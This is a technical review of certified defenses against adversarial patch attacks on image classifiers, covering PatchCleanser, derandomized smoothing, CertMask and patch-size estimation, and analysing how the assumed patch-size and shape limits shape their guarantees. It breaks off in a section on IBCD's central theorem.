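# Assumed limits on patch size, shape and number in defenses against adversarial patches

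## Patch attacks and the limits that defenses assume

An adversarial patch is a restricted region of an image whose pixels an attacker can set to any values to make a vision model err. A physical patch is usually a printed sticker that the attacker puts on or near an object so that it appears in photos of that object. Most defenses assume that the attacker will stay within a patch budget, which limits the size, shape and number of patches. The budget is typically one square patch covering no more than 2 or 3 percent of the image. Some defenses have a mathematical proof that, on certain images, no patch within the budget can succeed, but a real attacker need not stay within the budget.

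The attack in this form goes back to *Adversarial Patch* (2017) by Brown, Mané and colleagues. Most earlier attacks changed every pixel of an image by a little. The attacker took an image $x$ and searched for an altered version $\hat{x}$ that the classifier would get wrong, subject to $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$, which means that no pixel value may move by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. A person comparing the two images sees no difference. But the attacker needs control over the whole image, and somebody who wants to fool a camera in the street rarely has that. Brown and colleagues dropped the limit $\varepsilon$ and confined the change to one place instead. They pasted a patch $p$ into many training images $x$, at random locations $l$ and with random rotations and scalings $t$, and adjusted its pixels to maximize the average log-probability of a class $\hat{y}$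 that they had picked:

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p,x,l,t))\right]$$

Here $A(p,x,l,t)$ is the image with the transformed patch pasted in. Since the average runs over many scenes, the attacker doesn't need to know any particular scene. The classifier VGG16 labeled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When the printed sticker was also on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

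Brown and colleagues' method doesn't require a square patch or a particular size. They masked the patch so that it could take any shape, and they tested it at a range of scales. They noted that a patch meant to work on every scene has to be considerably larger than one tuned to a single image. They also argued that attackers may not care whether anyone notices the patch, because many systems run without a person checking each input.

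### Tests, proofs and alarms

An empirical defense is supported only by tests against particular attacks, and later attacks defeated the early defenses. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (Naseer, Khan and Porikli, 2018) proposed damping the parts of an image where neighboring pixel values change sharply, as they tend to do inside a patch. Jamie Hayes's digital watermarking defense, from the same year, masked dense clusters of pixels with an unusually strong influence on the classifier's loss. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) attacked both on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. With gradient smoothing, accuracy was 78% against a 42×42-pixel patch optimized without regard to the defense. When the attack took the smoothing step into account, accuracy fell to 14%, and to 3% with a 60×60 patch. With watermarking, accuracy fell from 56%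 to 13% at the smaller size. Accuracy fell this far even though the attacker could place patches only in the corners of the image.

A certified defense comes with a proof that no attack within the budget can succeed on certain images, regardless of how the attacker finds the patch or how much they know about the defense. Chiang and colleagues built the first certified defense against patches. Because the proof holds for only some images, papers report both clean accuracy, the share of unattacked test images that the defended model classifies correctly, and certified robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model is proven to classify correctly under every attack within the budget. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) reached 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 62.1% certified robust accuracy against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels, placed anywhere in the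 image.

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack, and it can be far below the accuracy measured against an actual attack, because an image without a certificate is not necessarily vulnerable. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) put an ordinarily trained network inside PatchCleanser and could certify only 4.8% of their traffic-sign images. The same system still classified 74.6% of them correctly after they added adversarial patches, though this figure probably overstates the defense's robustness because the attack targeted the classifier without PatchCleanser.

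Certification in this sense also requires the true label, so it applies to a labeled test set. In *PatchCleanser*, Xiang and colleagues write that they do not aim to guarantee robustness for individual images in the wild. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses the separate problem of certifying inputs that arrive in use.

Some certified defenses recover the right label despite the patch, while others only raise an alarm. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines certified detection as a guarantee that the defender catches every harmful patched version of a certified image, though the defender may not learn what the image shows. An early example, the defense in *Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020), slides a grey square over the image, classifies each partly hidden copy, and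 raises an alarm if different clusters of copies agree on different labels. McCoyd and colleagues count an image as certified accurate if the model classifies the untouched version correctly without an alarm and every attack within the budget either leaves the label unchanged or sets off the alarm.

A more sensitive alarm raises certified accuracy but also goes off on clean images, which lowers clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32×32-pixel images, one setting of Minority Reports gave 92.4% clean and 43.8% certified accuracy, and another gave 78.8% and 77.6%.

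Figures for detection and recovery are therefore not directly comparable, and detection is easier to prove. When Xiang and colleagues ran Minority Reports and PatchCleanser with the same masks on ImageNet, Minority Reports certified up to 74.3% of images, but at a clean accuracy of about 84%, both methods certified roughly 60%. Detection also has a practical drawback, because an attacker who cannot change the label can still repeatedly trigger the alarm. That may be tolerable where a person can take over, but much less so in a driverless car. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) likewise lists frequent use of fallback strategies as the drawback of detection.

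### The region set

The formal version of the patch budget is the region set $\mathcal{R}$, the set of all pixel regions that the attacker may alter. In the notation of *PatchCleanser*, a region $r$ is an array of the same height and width as the image, with 0 for pixels inside the region and 1 for pixels outside. The images that an attacker can produce from an original $x$ are then

$$\mathcal{A}_{\mathcal{R}}(x) = \{\, r \odot x + (1-r) \odot x' \;:\; r \in \mathcal{R},\; x' \text{ any image} \,\}$$

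where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The attacked image equals the original outside $r$ and can be anything at all inside it, for some $r$ in $\mathcal{R}$. Some papers swap the 0s and 1s, which changes nothing else. A recovery certificate for $x$ with true label $y$ means that the defended model outputs $y$ on every image in $\mathcal{A}_{\mathcal{R}}(x)$.

$\mathcal{R}$ contains all the restrictions on the attacker. The content $x'$ can be anything, so a certificate covers a picture of a flower as well as colored noise. An attacker who may change a region may also leave some of its pixels unchanged, so, as Chiang and colleagues point out, a certificate for squares also holds against any non-square patch that fits inside the square. It also covers two small stickers if one allowed square can contain both, but not if they are too far apart to fit.

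For one 5×5 square on a CIFAR-10 image, $\mathcal{R}$ has 28 × 28 = 784 members, one for each position. If the attacker could instead pick any 25 pixels, adjacent or not, $\mathcal{R}$ would have about $10^{50}$ members. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, describe the patch attack as this sparse attack restricted to pixels that form a block. They first applied an existing defense against sparse attacks to patch attacks and got poor certified accuracy. Their own defense does much better because it uses the fact that the pixels form a block. The proofs therefore depend on the limits on shape and number, and a defender cannot drop those limits and keep the result.

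### One square, anywhere

In the standard research setting, $\mathcal{R}$ contains every possible placement of a single square, and the defender knows an upper bound on the square's size. The setting otherwise favors the attacker, who knows the full defense and can choose the patch's content and location freely, even covering the object itself.

In *PatchCleanser*, Xiang and colleagues give three reasons for assuming a single square patch. It allows comparison with earlier work. Defending against one is already extremely hard, because the attacker can choose its content and location. And defenses against faint whole-image changes make a similar assumption, since they need to know which norm the attacker respects and how large $\varepsilon$ is. A year earlier, in *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) had also stressed the difficulty, calling high-performance provable robustness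 against even one patch an unsolved problem. McCoyd and colleagues instead restrict the attacker to a square "for simplicity", and Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, assume a rectangular patch to make the analysis tractable.

Comparability, difficulty and convenience are good reasons for a research program to assume limits on patches, but they have no bearing on what an attacker will do. The analogy with norm bounds is a slightly better reason, because both kinds of defense need a number in advance, but it seems a weak justification for any particular number. A small $\varepsilon$ has a rationale outside the proof, because people start to see the change beyond some point. That rationale doesn't apply to a sticker, which is visible at any size and which Brown and colleagues introduced specifically for attackers who don't mind it being seen.

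In *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Metzen and Yatsura (2021) also saw "no reason to assume attackers will restrict themselves to square patches", and designed their defense, BagCert, for rectangles of varying proportions.

The assumed patch sizes are small. A 224×224 image, the usual input for ImageNet classifiers, has 50,176 pixels, so a 1% patch is a square of about 22×22 pixels, a 2% patch about 32×32 (one seventh of the image's width) and a 3% patch about 39×39. On CIFAR-10, the usual 0.4% and 2.4% patches are squares of 2×2 and 5×5. These percentages depend on the camera's distance as well as the sticker's size. If the camera moves to half the distance, the same sticker covers roughly four times as many pixels.

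The 2% figure seems to have started as a demonstration of how little an attacker needs. *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) fooled the classifier Inception v3 with visible noise on up to 2% of the pixels, none of them over the main object. Naseer, Khan and Porikli tested their defense against LaVAN noise of 42×42 pixels, about 2% of the image, and also at 3% and 4%. Levine and Feizi certified against 42×42 patches on 299×299 images, and Metzen and Yatsura, who worked at 224×224, used 32×32 patches to stay comparable. In this way, 2% became a common upper limit on the patch size that certificates cover. Naseer and colleagues used 95×95 pixels, about 10% of the image, for the printable patch of Brown and colleagues, which has to work on any scene.

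McCoyd and colleagues certified against 5×5 patches on all their datasets because Chiang and colleagues had used that size. Their own measurements of how attack success grows with patch size show no natural limit at 5×5. On MNIST, a set of 28×28 images of handwritten digits, the attack success rate (the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker gets the intended error) was 19% for 4×4 patches, 45% for 6×6 and 80% for 8×8.

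Recent papers still follow this convention. Saxena and colleagues (November 2026) assume one square patch covering 2.4% of the pixels, at any location and with any content. In *MRCert* (October 2026), Zhou and colleagues model the patch as a square region and allow one patch by default.

### What each defense takes as given

The main certified defenses differ in how strictly they assume a single square patch. The table lists the assumptions behind their main results and any extensions that the papers report or discuss.

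| Defense | Size | Shape | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds, Chiang and colleagues | Prescribed in advance | Square; other shapes in additional tests | One; preliminary results for scattered pixels |
| Derandomized smoothing, Levine and Feizi | A given $m \times m$ | Square | One |
| PatchGuard, Xiang and colleagues | Known upper bound | Contiguous, mainly square; other shapes in an appendix | One; several discussed in an appendix |
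| Minority Reports, McCoyd and colleagues | Known maximum | Square; other shapes only if known in advance | One |
| BagCert, Metzen and Yatsura | Needed for certification; training covers a range | Rectangles of varying proportions | One |
| PatchCleanser, Xiang and colleagues | Conservative estimate | Square; sets of rectangles as an extension | One; two as an extension |
| CertMask, Lyu and colleagues | Known width and height | Solid rectangle; squares in the tests | One |

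Minority Reports can handle a rectangular or even an arbitrary patch outline, but the defender must know the outline before the attack to build the hiding region from it. PatchCleanser has a milder form of this dependence because the defender can prepare for a whole list of shapes. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that underestimating the size or shape undermines the robustness. BagCert is the most flexible about size, since one trained model can be used for certification against many patch sizes, but each certificate still refers to a stated set of regions. Lyu and colleagues leave the case of an unknown patch size to future work.

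## How the maximum patch size enters a certificate

A certified defense has to rule out a successful attack by any patch in the region set. A single 32×32 square on a 224×224 image has 193 × 193 = 37,249 possible positions, and the attacker can fill its 1,024 pixels with anything. The two main kinds of proof avoid testing each patch individually. Voting defenses limit how many votes a patch can change, and masking defenses ensure that at least one mask hides the patch completely. Both use the patch size $p$, but at different points, which affects how much of the guarantee still holds when a patch is slightly larger than assumed.

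### How many votes a patch can change

A voting defense classifies many small pieces of an image separately and returns the label with the most votes. In derandomized smoothing, the version that Levine and Feizi introduced, a piece is either a band of columns $b$ pixels wide or a block of $b \times b$ pixels. The defense runs its base classifier on every possible piece, with the rest of the image blanked out. Bands that run off one edge continue at the opposite edge, so an image 224 pixels wide has 224 bands.

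A patch can change a piece's vote only if the two overlap. Suppose the patch occupies columns $c$ to $c+p-1$. A band that starts at column $j$ occupies columns $j$ to $j+b-1$, so it overlaps the patch exactly when $c-b+1 \le j \le c+p-1$. That makes $p+b-1$ starting columns. For blocks, the same count applies to rows and columns separately. The number of pieces that a patch can touch, $\Delta$, is therefore

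$$\Delta_{\text{band}} = p+b-1, \qquad \Delta_{\text{block}} = (p+b-1)^2$$

In the worst case, the attacker turns every one of these votes from the winning label to the runner-up. Each switch takes one vote from the winner and gives one to the rival, which shrinks the lead by two. If $n_c(x)$ is the number of pieces of image $x$ that vote for label $c$, then no $p \times p$ patch can change the result as long as

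$$n_c(x) > \max_{c' \neq c} n_{c'}(x) + 2\Delta$$

*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) uses this form of the condition. Levine and Feizi's original condition also accepts a lead of exactly $2\Delta$ if the tie-breaking rule favors the winner. The argument holds however the base classifier reacts to adversarial pixels, because it treats the attacker as controlling every vote that the patch touches.

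Salman and colleagues used bands 19 pixels wide on 224×224 images. A 32-pixel patch touches up to 50 of them, so the winning label needs a lead of more than 100 votes out of 224. If all other votes go to one rival, at least 163 bands (73%) must vote for the winner. Each extra pixel of patch width raises the required lead by two votes. At 39 pixels, or 3% of the image, the lead must exceed 114. From 94 pixels on, even a unanimous vote is not enough. Consistent with this, Xiang and colleagues found that derandomized smoothing certified no ImageNet images against 96-pixel patches.

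The requirement grows faster with blocks. In Levine and Feizi's example of an 8×8 image, a 3×3 patch touches 16 of the 64 possible 2×2 blocks. A 4×4 patch would touch 25. A 5×5 patch would touch 36, which is more than half, so no certificate would be possible.

Narrower pieces reduce $\Delta$ but show the base classifier less of the image. Certified accuracy also depends heavily on the quality of that classifier. With 19-pixel bands and a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, Salman and colleagues certified 18.3% of ImageNet images against a 2% patch. With a large vision transformer, which splits the image into tiles and can drop the blank ones, they certified 38.3%. They then widened the bands to 37 pixels at test time, which raised the required lead from more than 100 votes to more than 136. Certified accuracy was almost unchanged at 38.2%, while clean accuracy rose from 69.3% to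 73.2%. Presumably the votes became accurate enough to offset the stricter requirement.

The defender picks $b$ and the pieces vote without using $p$, which matters only when someone checks whether the lead is large enough. Each image has its own largest certified patch size. With 19-pixel bands, an image whose winning label leads by 140 votes is certified against patches up to 51 pixels wide. If the defender planned for 32 pixels and the attacker uses 33, only images with a lead of 101 or 102 votes lose their certificates. One trained model can certify against many patch sizes. Salman and colleagues' transformer certified 43.8%, 38.3% and 34.3% of images against patches covering 1%, 2% and 3% of the image.

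### Hiding the patch

PatchCleanser masks parts of the image and classifies the rest. This allows much higher clean accuracy than voting on narrow bands of the image, but the defender has to choose the masks based on an assumed patch size.

The masks form a covering mask set $\mathcal{M}$ for the region set $\mathcal{R}$, which means that for every region the attacker may use, at least one mask hides all of it. With masks written as arrays in the same way as regions, the condition is

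$$\forall\, r \in \mathcal{R}\;\; \exists\, m \in \mathcal{M} \;\text{ such that }\; m[i,j] \le r[i,j] \;\text{ for all pixels } (i,j)$$

The defender doesn't know which mask hides the patch. A majority vote over the masked images would not help, because most masks leave at least part of the patch visible, and the attacker may control all of those predictions. PatchCleanser's double-masking algorithm uses a second round of masks to find the trustworthy minority:

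1. Apply each mask to the input on its own and classify the result. If all predictions agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, note the majority label and take each mask whose prediction disagrees with it. Add every mask in the set as a second mask and classify again. If all of these two-mask predictions match the disagreeing label, return that label.
3. If no disagreeing label passes this check, return the majority label.

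Xiang and colleagues prove that the algorithm always returns the true label $y$ of an attacked image if the classifier $F$ has two-mask correctness on the clean image $x$:

$$F(x \odot m_0 \odot m_1) = y \quad \text{for all } m_0, m_1 \in \mathcal{M}$$

The two masks may be the same, so this includes being correct under every single mask.

The proof depends on the mask $m^*$ that hides the patch. Under $m^*$, the attacked image $x'$ and the clean image $x$ are identical, so $F(x' \odot m^*) = y$. Step 1 can return a wrong label only if every one-mask prediction is wrong, but the prediction under $m^*$ is right. Step 2 can return a wrong label only if some mask $m$ gives the same wrong label under every second mask. One of the second masks is $m^*$, and $x' \odot m \odot m^*$ equals $x \odot m \odot m^*$, which the classifier labels correctly. If the majority label in step 3 is wrong, $m^*$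 is one of the disagreeing masks. Since $m^*$ hides every adversarial pixel, its two-mask predictions are all $y$, and the algorithm would already have returned $y$ in step 2.

To certify an image, the defender classifies it under every pair of masks. With 36 masks, this takes 666 predictions, 630 with two different masks and 36 with a single mask. The image is certified only if all of them are correct. In ordinary use, the algorithm usually stops after 36 predictions on a clean image, because the one-mask predictions agree.

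The patch size $p$ doesn't appear in the three steps or in two-mask correctness. It enters through the existence of $m^*$. Along one axis of the image, a mask of width $m$ that starts at pixel $i$ hides every patch that starts between $i$ and $i+m-p$. The next mask starts at $i+s$, where $s$ is the stride. There is no gap between them if $i+m-p$ reaches at least $i+s-1$, which gives the rule

$$m = p + s - 1$$

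For an image of width $n$ and $k$ masks per axis, Xiang and colleagues set the stride to $s = \lceil (n-p+1)/k \rceil$. They do the same for the other axis, which gives $k^2$ masks in total.

### A patch one pixel too large

For $n=224$, $p=32$ and six masks per axis, the stride is $\lceil 193/6 \rceil = 33$ and the mask width is $32+33-1 = 64$. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, with the last one moved back to end at the image edge. A 32-pixel patch can start anywhere from 0 to 192. The masks hide patches that start at 0–32, 33–65, 66–98, 99–131, 132–164 and 160–192, so they cover every position.

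Along each axis, a 33-pixel patch can start at 192 positions, from 0 to 191. The masks now hide patches that start at 0–31, 33–64, 66–97, 99–130, 132–163 and 160–191, but not at 32, 65, 98 or 131. A mask hides the whole patch only if it covers it along both axes, which happens for 188 × 188 = 35,344 of the 36,864 placements. In the other 1,520, or 4.1%, no mask fully covers the patch. The table gives the same count for other square patches against this mask set.

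| Side of the square (pixels) | Share of the image | Placements that no mask fully hides |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2.0% | 0% |
| 33 | 2.2% | 4.1% |
| 34 | 2.3% | 8.2% |
| 39 | 3.0% | 29.7% |
| 45 | 4.0% | 55.6% |
| 65 | 8.4% | 100% |

This mask set certifies no images against 33-pixel patches, because Xiang and colleagues' certification procedure checks coverage before predictions and rejects every image if any allowed patch region is left uncovered. Salman and colleagues similarly note that PatchGuard's best published results come from a separate model for each patch size, and that each model has 0% certified accuracy against larger patches.

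A weaker guarantee still holds. The proof works for each placement separately, so an image with two-mask correctness is still safe from a 33-pixel patch at any of the 35,344 covered placements. But the attacker in this setting knows the masks and can choose one of the other 1,520 placements. An attacker who can't control the position to the pixel would still hit one of these by chance in about 1 of every 25 images, and a camera moving past a sticker takes many images.

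A patch that escapes coverage may also still fail as an attack. Suppose the patch occupies columns 32 to 64, at a height where the masks do cover it. The mask over columns 0–63 hides all of it except column 64, and the mask over columns 33–96 hides all of it except column 32. Either mask leaves the attacker a strip of 33 pixels out of 1,089. Fooling a good classifier with that strip alone may be very hard, but the attacker may not have to, because the algorithm discards a correct minority label as soon as one second mask produces a different prediction. It would be enough to make most one-mask predictions agree on a wrong label and then, for each mask that almost hides the patch, to use the strip to change a single two-mask prediction. That could be feasible on images where one of the 666 predictions was only narrowly correct, and infeasible on others. The theorem does not show which images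 are vulnerable, so someone would have to test this by attacking the defense.

Compared with voting, then, masking gives stronger guarantees up to the planned size and none at all beyond it.

### The price of a generous estimate

The obvious precaution is to plan for a larger patch than one expects. Xiang and colleagues measured how much this reduces performance for a vision transformer on ImageNet, using 36 masks in every case. In the table, the mask widths follow from the rule above, and the fourth column gives the largest share of the image that two masks can hide together.

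| Planned patch (pixels) | Share of the image | Mask width (pixels) | Hidden by two masks | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 22×22 | 1% | about 55 | 12% | 66.4% |
| 32×32 | 2% | 64 | 16% | 62.1% |
| 39×39 | 3% | 69 | 19% | 59.0% |
| 64×64 | 8% | 90 | 32% | 46.1% |
| 112×112 | 25% | 130 | 65% | 20.5% |

Each row has its own mask set, and a defense built for the 2% row has no certificate in the rows below it. The last column therefore shows how well the classifier handles missing content, not how one defense declines as patches grow. In the last row, the classifier has to recognize the object under every pair of masks, with up to 65% of the image hidden.

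Clean accuracy is much less sensitive. It stays above 80% even when the masks are large enough for a 112×112 patch, and collapses only at extreme sizes (to 0.1% at 192×192). Agreement among the one-mask predictions is usually enough to give a clean image the right label, so the image doesn't need to pass all 666 tests.

Xiang and colleagues also tested overestimates, raising the estimated area of a 32×32 patch to as much as four times its true value. Clean accuracy hardly changed, while certified accuracy fell gradually and stayed well above that of all earlier defenses. They describe the overall impact as small, which is true of clean accuracy. But two-mask correctness depends on the masks and not on the actual patch, so a fourfold overestimate should give about the same certified accuracy as planning for 64×64 patches, which is 46%, a loss of 16 percentage points. A factor of four in area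 is also not a very generous margin, since it only allows for a camera at half the expected distance.

Part of the loss in certified accuracy comes from limited computation. With 36 masks, each mask needs four times the area of a 2% patch so that together they cover every patch position. With a stride of one pixel, the masks could be exactly as large as the patch, but there would be 37,249 of them and almost 700 million pairs. Within the feasible range, using more masks improves certified accuracy. Xiang and colleagues' most accurate setting certified 62.2% of images against a 2% patch and took 672 milliseconds per image. A faster setting with fewer and larger masks took 79 milliseconds and certified 44.3%.

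How much a mask reduces accuracy also depends on where the useful information is. Saxena and colleagues planned for a patch covering 2.4% of a traffic-sign image, or 5×5 pixels at the lower of their two resolutions. The masks for this patch are 9×9 pixels and hide about 8% of the image, which is enough to cover the digits on a speed-limit sign. When they applied single masks to a normally trained network, the error rate was about 3% for masks at the border but 50% to 59% for the four masks over the center. With the digits hidden, signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same, and none of the 651 speed-limit images in the test were certified.

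Training can recover much of this. Saxena and colleagues trained the network on images hidden by random pairs of the defense's own masks, with extra weight on the center. With the masks and the proof unchanged, their larger model's certified accuracy rose from 4.8% to 60.0%, and its clean accuracy with the defense fell from 96.1% to 93.7%.

Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, had already taken a similar approach on ImageNet, training on the masks that hurt the classifier most. An exhaustive search over 36 masks would take 666 predictions per training image, so they used a greedy search that took about 26. It found the worst coarse mask, refined it with smaller ones, and then repeated the process for the second mask. Their version of ordinary PatchCleanser certified 65.2%, 61.2% and 58.1%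 of images for 1%, 2% and 3% patches. The new training raised these figures to 65.6%, 63.1% and 62.3%, with a clean accuracy of 82.0% instead of about 83%. Raising the assumed patch size from 1% to 3% therefore lowered certified accuracy by 3.3 points instead of 7.1.

Training probably couldn't do the same for very large patches, because some pairs of masks hide the object entirely. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends PatchCleanser to images with several labels and reports results for patches well beyond the usual size range. It measures performance by average precision, which combines precision at different levels of recall. On the MS-COCO benchmark, the higher of its two certified bounds on this score was 51.2 for patches covering 0.5% of the image, 38.0 at 2%, 19.7 at 8% and 6.2 at 32%.

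All of these figures are for a single square. Other shapes need additional masks, and several patches need combinations of masks.

### CertMask

Lyu and colleagues try to avoid the second round of masking. Their defense, CertMask, uses many overlapping masks, placed so that every possible patch position lies completely under at least $k$ of them. They call this $k$-fold coverage. Here $k$ is not the number of masks per axis.

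The patch size enters in much the same way as in PatchCleanser. A mask of width $M$ hides a patch of width $p$ exactly when the center of the patch lies within a central stretch of length $M-p$. To cover each position $k = k_x k_y$ times, CertMask places the masks $(M-p)/k_x$ apart horizontally and $(M-p)/k_y$ apart vertically. For a square image of width $n$ and a square patch, this takes

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{k_x n}{M-p} \right\rceil \cdot \left\lceil \frac{k_y n}{M-p} \right\rceil$$

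masks. The formula needs an exact value for $p$, which is where CertMask's assumption of a rectangle with known width and height comes in. A larger patch loses some of its $k$ covering masks, and once $p$ exceeds $M$, no mask can hide it.

CertMask then classifies each masked image once. If all predictions agree, it returns the common label. If they disagree and some label appears exactly $k$ times, it returns that label, on the reasoning that the $k$ masks that hide the patch all give the right answer. Otherwise it returns the majority label.

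With a vision transformer and sixfold coverage, Lyu and colleagues report certified accuracies on ImageNet of 77.6%, 75.5% and 74.0% for patch sizes of 1%, 2% and 3%, with clean accuracy between 84.1% and 84.5%. The 2% result is 13.4 points above PatchCleanser's. These are the highest published figures for a defense meant to recover the label, but the proof has a serious problem.

The paper's four theorems establish when a mask hides a patch, how many masks are necessary, and how close one of the layouts comes to that minimum. None of them shows that the voting rule returns the true label of an attacked image, and the rule as Lyu and colleagues describe it doesn't seem to guarantee this. At the 2% setting, the masks are 48 pixels wide and the patch is 32, so the formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks, six of which hide the patch. Suppose the classifier gives the same wrong label under 1,100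 of the other masks and the correct label under the remaining 70. The correct label then has 76 votes rather than exactly six, so the rule falls back on the majority and CertMask returns the wrong label.

This can happen even if the attacker isn't aiming for it. Neighboring masks are only 5 to 8 pixels apart, so many masks hide most of the patch but not all of it, and some of those will probably restore the correct label. An attacker who knows the rule can also aim for this outcome, or try to make a wrong label appear exactly six times. PatchCleanser's second round is meant to tell the trustworthy predictions apart from those the attacker controls.

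It is therefore unclear what the reported percentages measure. They may be the share of images that the classifier gets right under each mask applied alone. This would explain much of the gain over PatchCleanser, since one 48-pixel mask hides less than 5% of the image, while two 64-pixel masks can hide 16%. It would also explain why Lyu and colleagues' own test at 3% gave the highest certified accuracy, 78.6%, with $k=1$, even though the correct label may then depend on a single vote. Using fewer masks gives the classifier fewer chances to make a mistake on a clean image, but it doesn't make a vote harder to manipulate.

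If a model classifies an image correctly under each mask applied on its own, the defense is certified to detect any patch attack that changes the image's label. The mask that hides the patch restores the correct label, and the defender can see that the predictions disagree. This condition doesn't certify that the defense will then choose the correct label.

The results for large patches raise a further doubt. Lyu and colleagues report a certified accuracy of about 66.8% against patches 130 pixels wide, which cover a third of the image. Masks for such patches must be wider than 130 pixels, but in their separate test of mask sizes, certified accuracy had already fallen to about 62% with 120-pixel masks.

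The speed advantage is also smaller than Lyu and colleagues' comparison suggests. The number of predictions grows linearly with the number of masks in their single masking round and quadratically in PatchCleanser's two, but their method uses more masks. By their formula, the 2% setting takes 1,176 predictions for every image, while PatchCleanser with 36 masks takes at most 666 and usually far fewer. Xiang and colleagues also describe a PatchCleanser variant that needs only a linear number of predictions even in the worst case and keeps the original guarantee, but has lower clean accuracy.

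### The strongest results

The table compares how defenses that recover the label perform on ImageNet against one square patch anywhere in the image. All figures are percentages. Those for Levine and Feizi come from the later comparison by Xiang and colleagues.

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Certified at 1% | Certified at 2% | Certified at 3% | Basis of the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and Feizi | 44.4 | 17.7 | 14.0 | 11.2 | Lead in votes |
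| Salman and colleagues | 69.3 | 43.8 | 38.3 | 34.3 | Lead in votes |
| Xiang and colleagues (PatchCleanser) | 83.8–84.1 | 66.4 | 62.1 | 59.0 | Two-mask correctness |
| Saha and colleagues | 82.0 | 65.6 | 63.1 | 62.3 | Two-mask correctness |
| Lyu and colleagues (CertMask) | 84.1–84.5 | 77.6 | 75.5 | 74.0 | Mask coverage, with no proof for the voting rule |

CertMask reports the highest figures by a wide margin, but no one has yet proved that its voting rule works, so the best results that count are those that rest on two-mask correctness. For 1% patches, PatchCleanser's original 66.4% is nearly the same as the 66.5% that Saha and colleagues got from a different network, ConvNeXt. For 2% patches, their transformer reached 63.1%, and Lyu and colleagues report 64.9% for the same training method. For 3% patches, the transformer reached 62.3%, or 63.8% with a search for the worst masks that took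 more computation. Progress on this measure has been slow since 2021, and most of it has come from better training rather than a new proof.

More recent work has mostly pursued other goals. *PatchCURE* (2023) is a framework for trading certified accuracy against clean accuracy and speed. In *MRCert*, Zhou and colleagues treat it as the state of the art among masking defenses. In their October 2026 comparison, PatchCURE certified 53.4% of ImageNet images against 32×32 patches, while the best voting defenses certified about 41%. MRCert certified 39.5%, because it uses up to four masks at a time to certify inputs that may already contain a patch.

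Certified detection, which only guarantees an alarm, achieves higher certified accuracy. Zhou and colleagues (2025) certify almost every image that their model classifies correctly, for patches covering 2% to 2.4% of the image.

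## Defenses that are not told the patch size

A defender using PatchCleanser has to choose the masks in advance, and the guarantee covers only patches no larger than the size those masks assume. Several later papers claim that their defenses don't need the patch size. One defense estimates it from the attacked image, another uses masks so large that the size matters much less, and a third blurs the parts of the image that influence the classifier most.

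### Estimating the size from the image

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches*, call it unrealistic for a defender to know the patch size accurately. Their defense, IBCD, estimates the side length of a square patch and passes the estimate to an existing certified defense, which in their tests is PatchCleanser. The estimation adapts PatchCleanser's double masking:

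1. Classify the input without a mask and note the label.
2. Apply every mask of the largest size, which should be large enough to hide any patch. If no mask changes the label, treat the image as clean and return a patch size of 0.
3. Otherwise, take each mask that changes the label, add every mask of the same size as a second mask, and check whether all these two-mask predictions agree. A mask that hides the patch should pass this check with the correct label, which the algorithm records.
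4. Repeat the check with smaller and smaller masks.
5. Stop when no mask passes, or when the predictions agree on a label other than the recorded one. Return the previous mask size as the estimate.

To save time, each round tries only masks that overlap a mask that passed the previous round. On CIFAR-10, this roughly halved the number of searches.

The table shows results for a vision transformer on ImageNet. The last two columns give PatchCleanser's certified accuracy when the defender plans for the true patch size and when the defender plans for the estimated patch size.

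| True size (pixels) | Estimated size (pixels) | Certified with true size | Certified with estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 51 | 57.9% | 53.3% |
| 50 | 85 | 53.2% | 31.9% |
| 70 | 107 | 43.4% | 22.9% |
| 90 | 131 | 31.7% | 15.6% |
| 110 | 141 | 22.0% | 9.6% |

Clean accuracy fell by less than 4 percentage points in every row. The estimates are too large mainly because the search is coarse. Yang and colleagues moved the masks 40 pixels at a time and shrank them by 20 pixels per round. A mask that moves in steps of 40 pixels must be 39 pixels wider than the patch to be sure of covering it. PatchCleanser then adds a margin for its own stride. With six masks per axis, its masks would be 62 pixels wide for a 30-pixel patch and 79 for the estimate of 51.

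The loss was much worse on CIFAR-10. For a ResNet-50 and a 3-pixel patch, the estimate was 9 pixels, and certified accuracy fell from 20.6% to 0.8%. The vision transformer's results are uninformative because its clean accuracy was 10% to 13%, about what random guessing achieves with ten classes.

For the last column of the table, Yang and colleagues averaged the estimates for each true size, rounded up, and calculated PatchCleanser's certified accuracy for that one number. This is why an estimate of 51 pixels gives almost the same result (53.3%) as a true size of 50 (53.2%). The column doesn't measure the whole two-stage defense either, because in actual use each image would get its own estimate, which the attacker could influence through the content of the patch. A certificate for the whole defense would have to hold for every mask set the attacker could make the defense use.

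### What the estimate relies on

IBCD's central theorem is that a mask is at least as large as the patch if and only if some mask of that size passes the agreement check. The proof requires two assumptions about the attacker.

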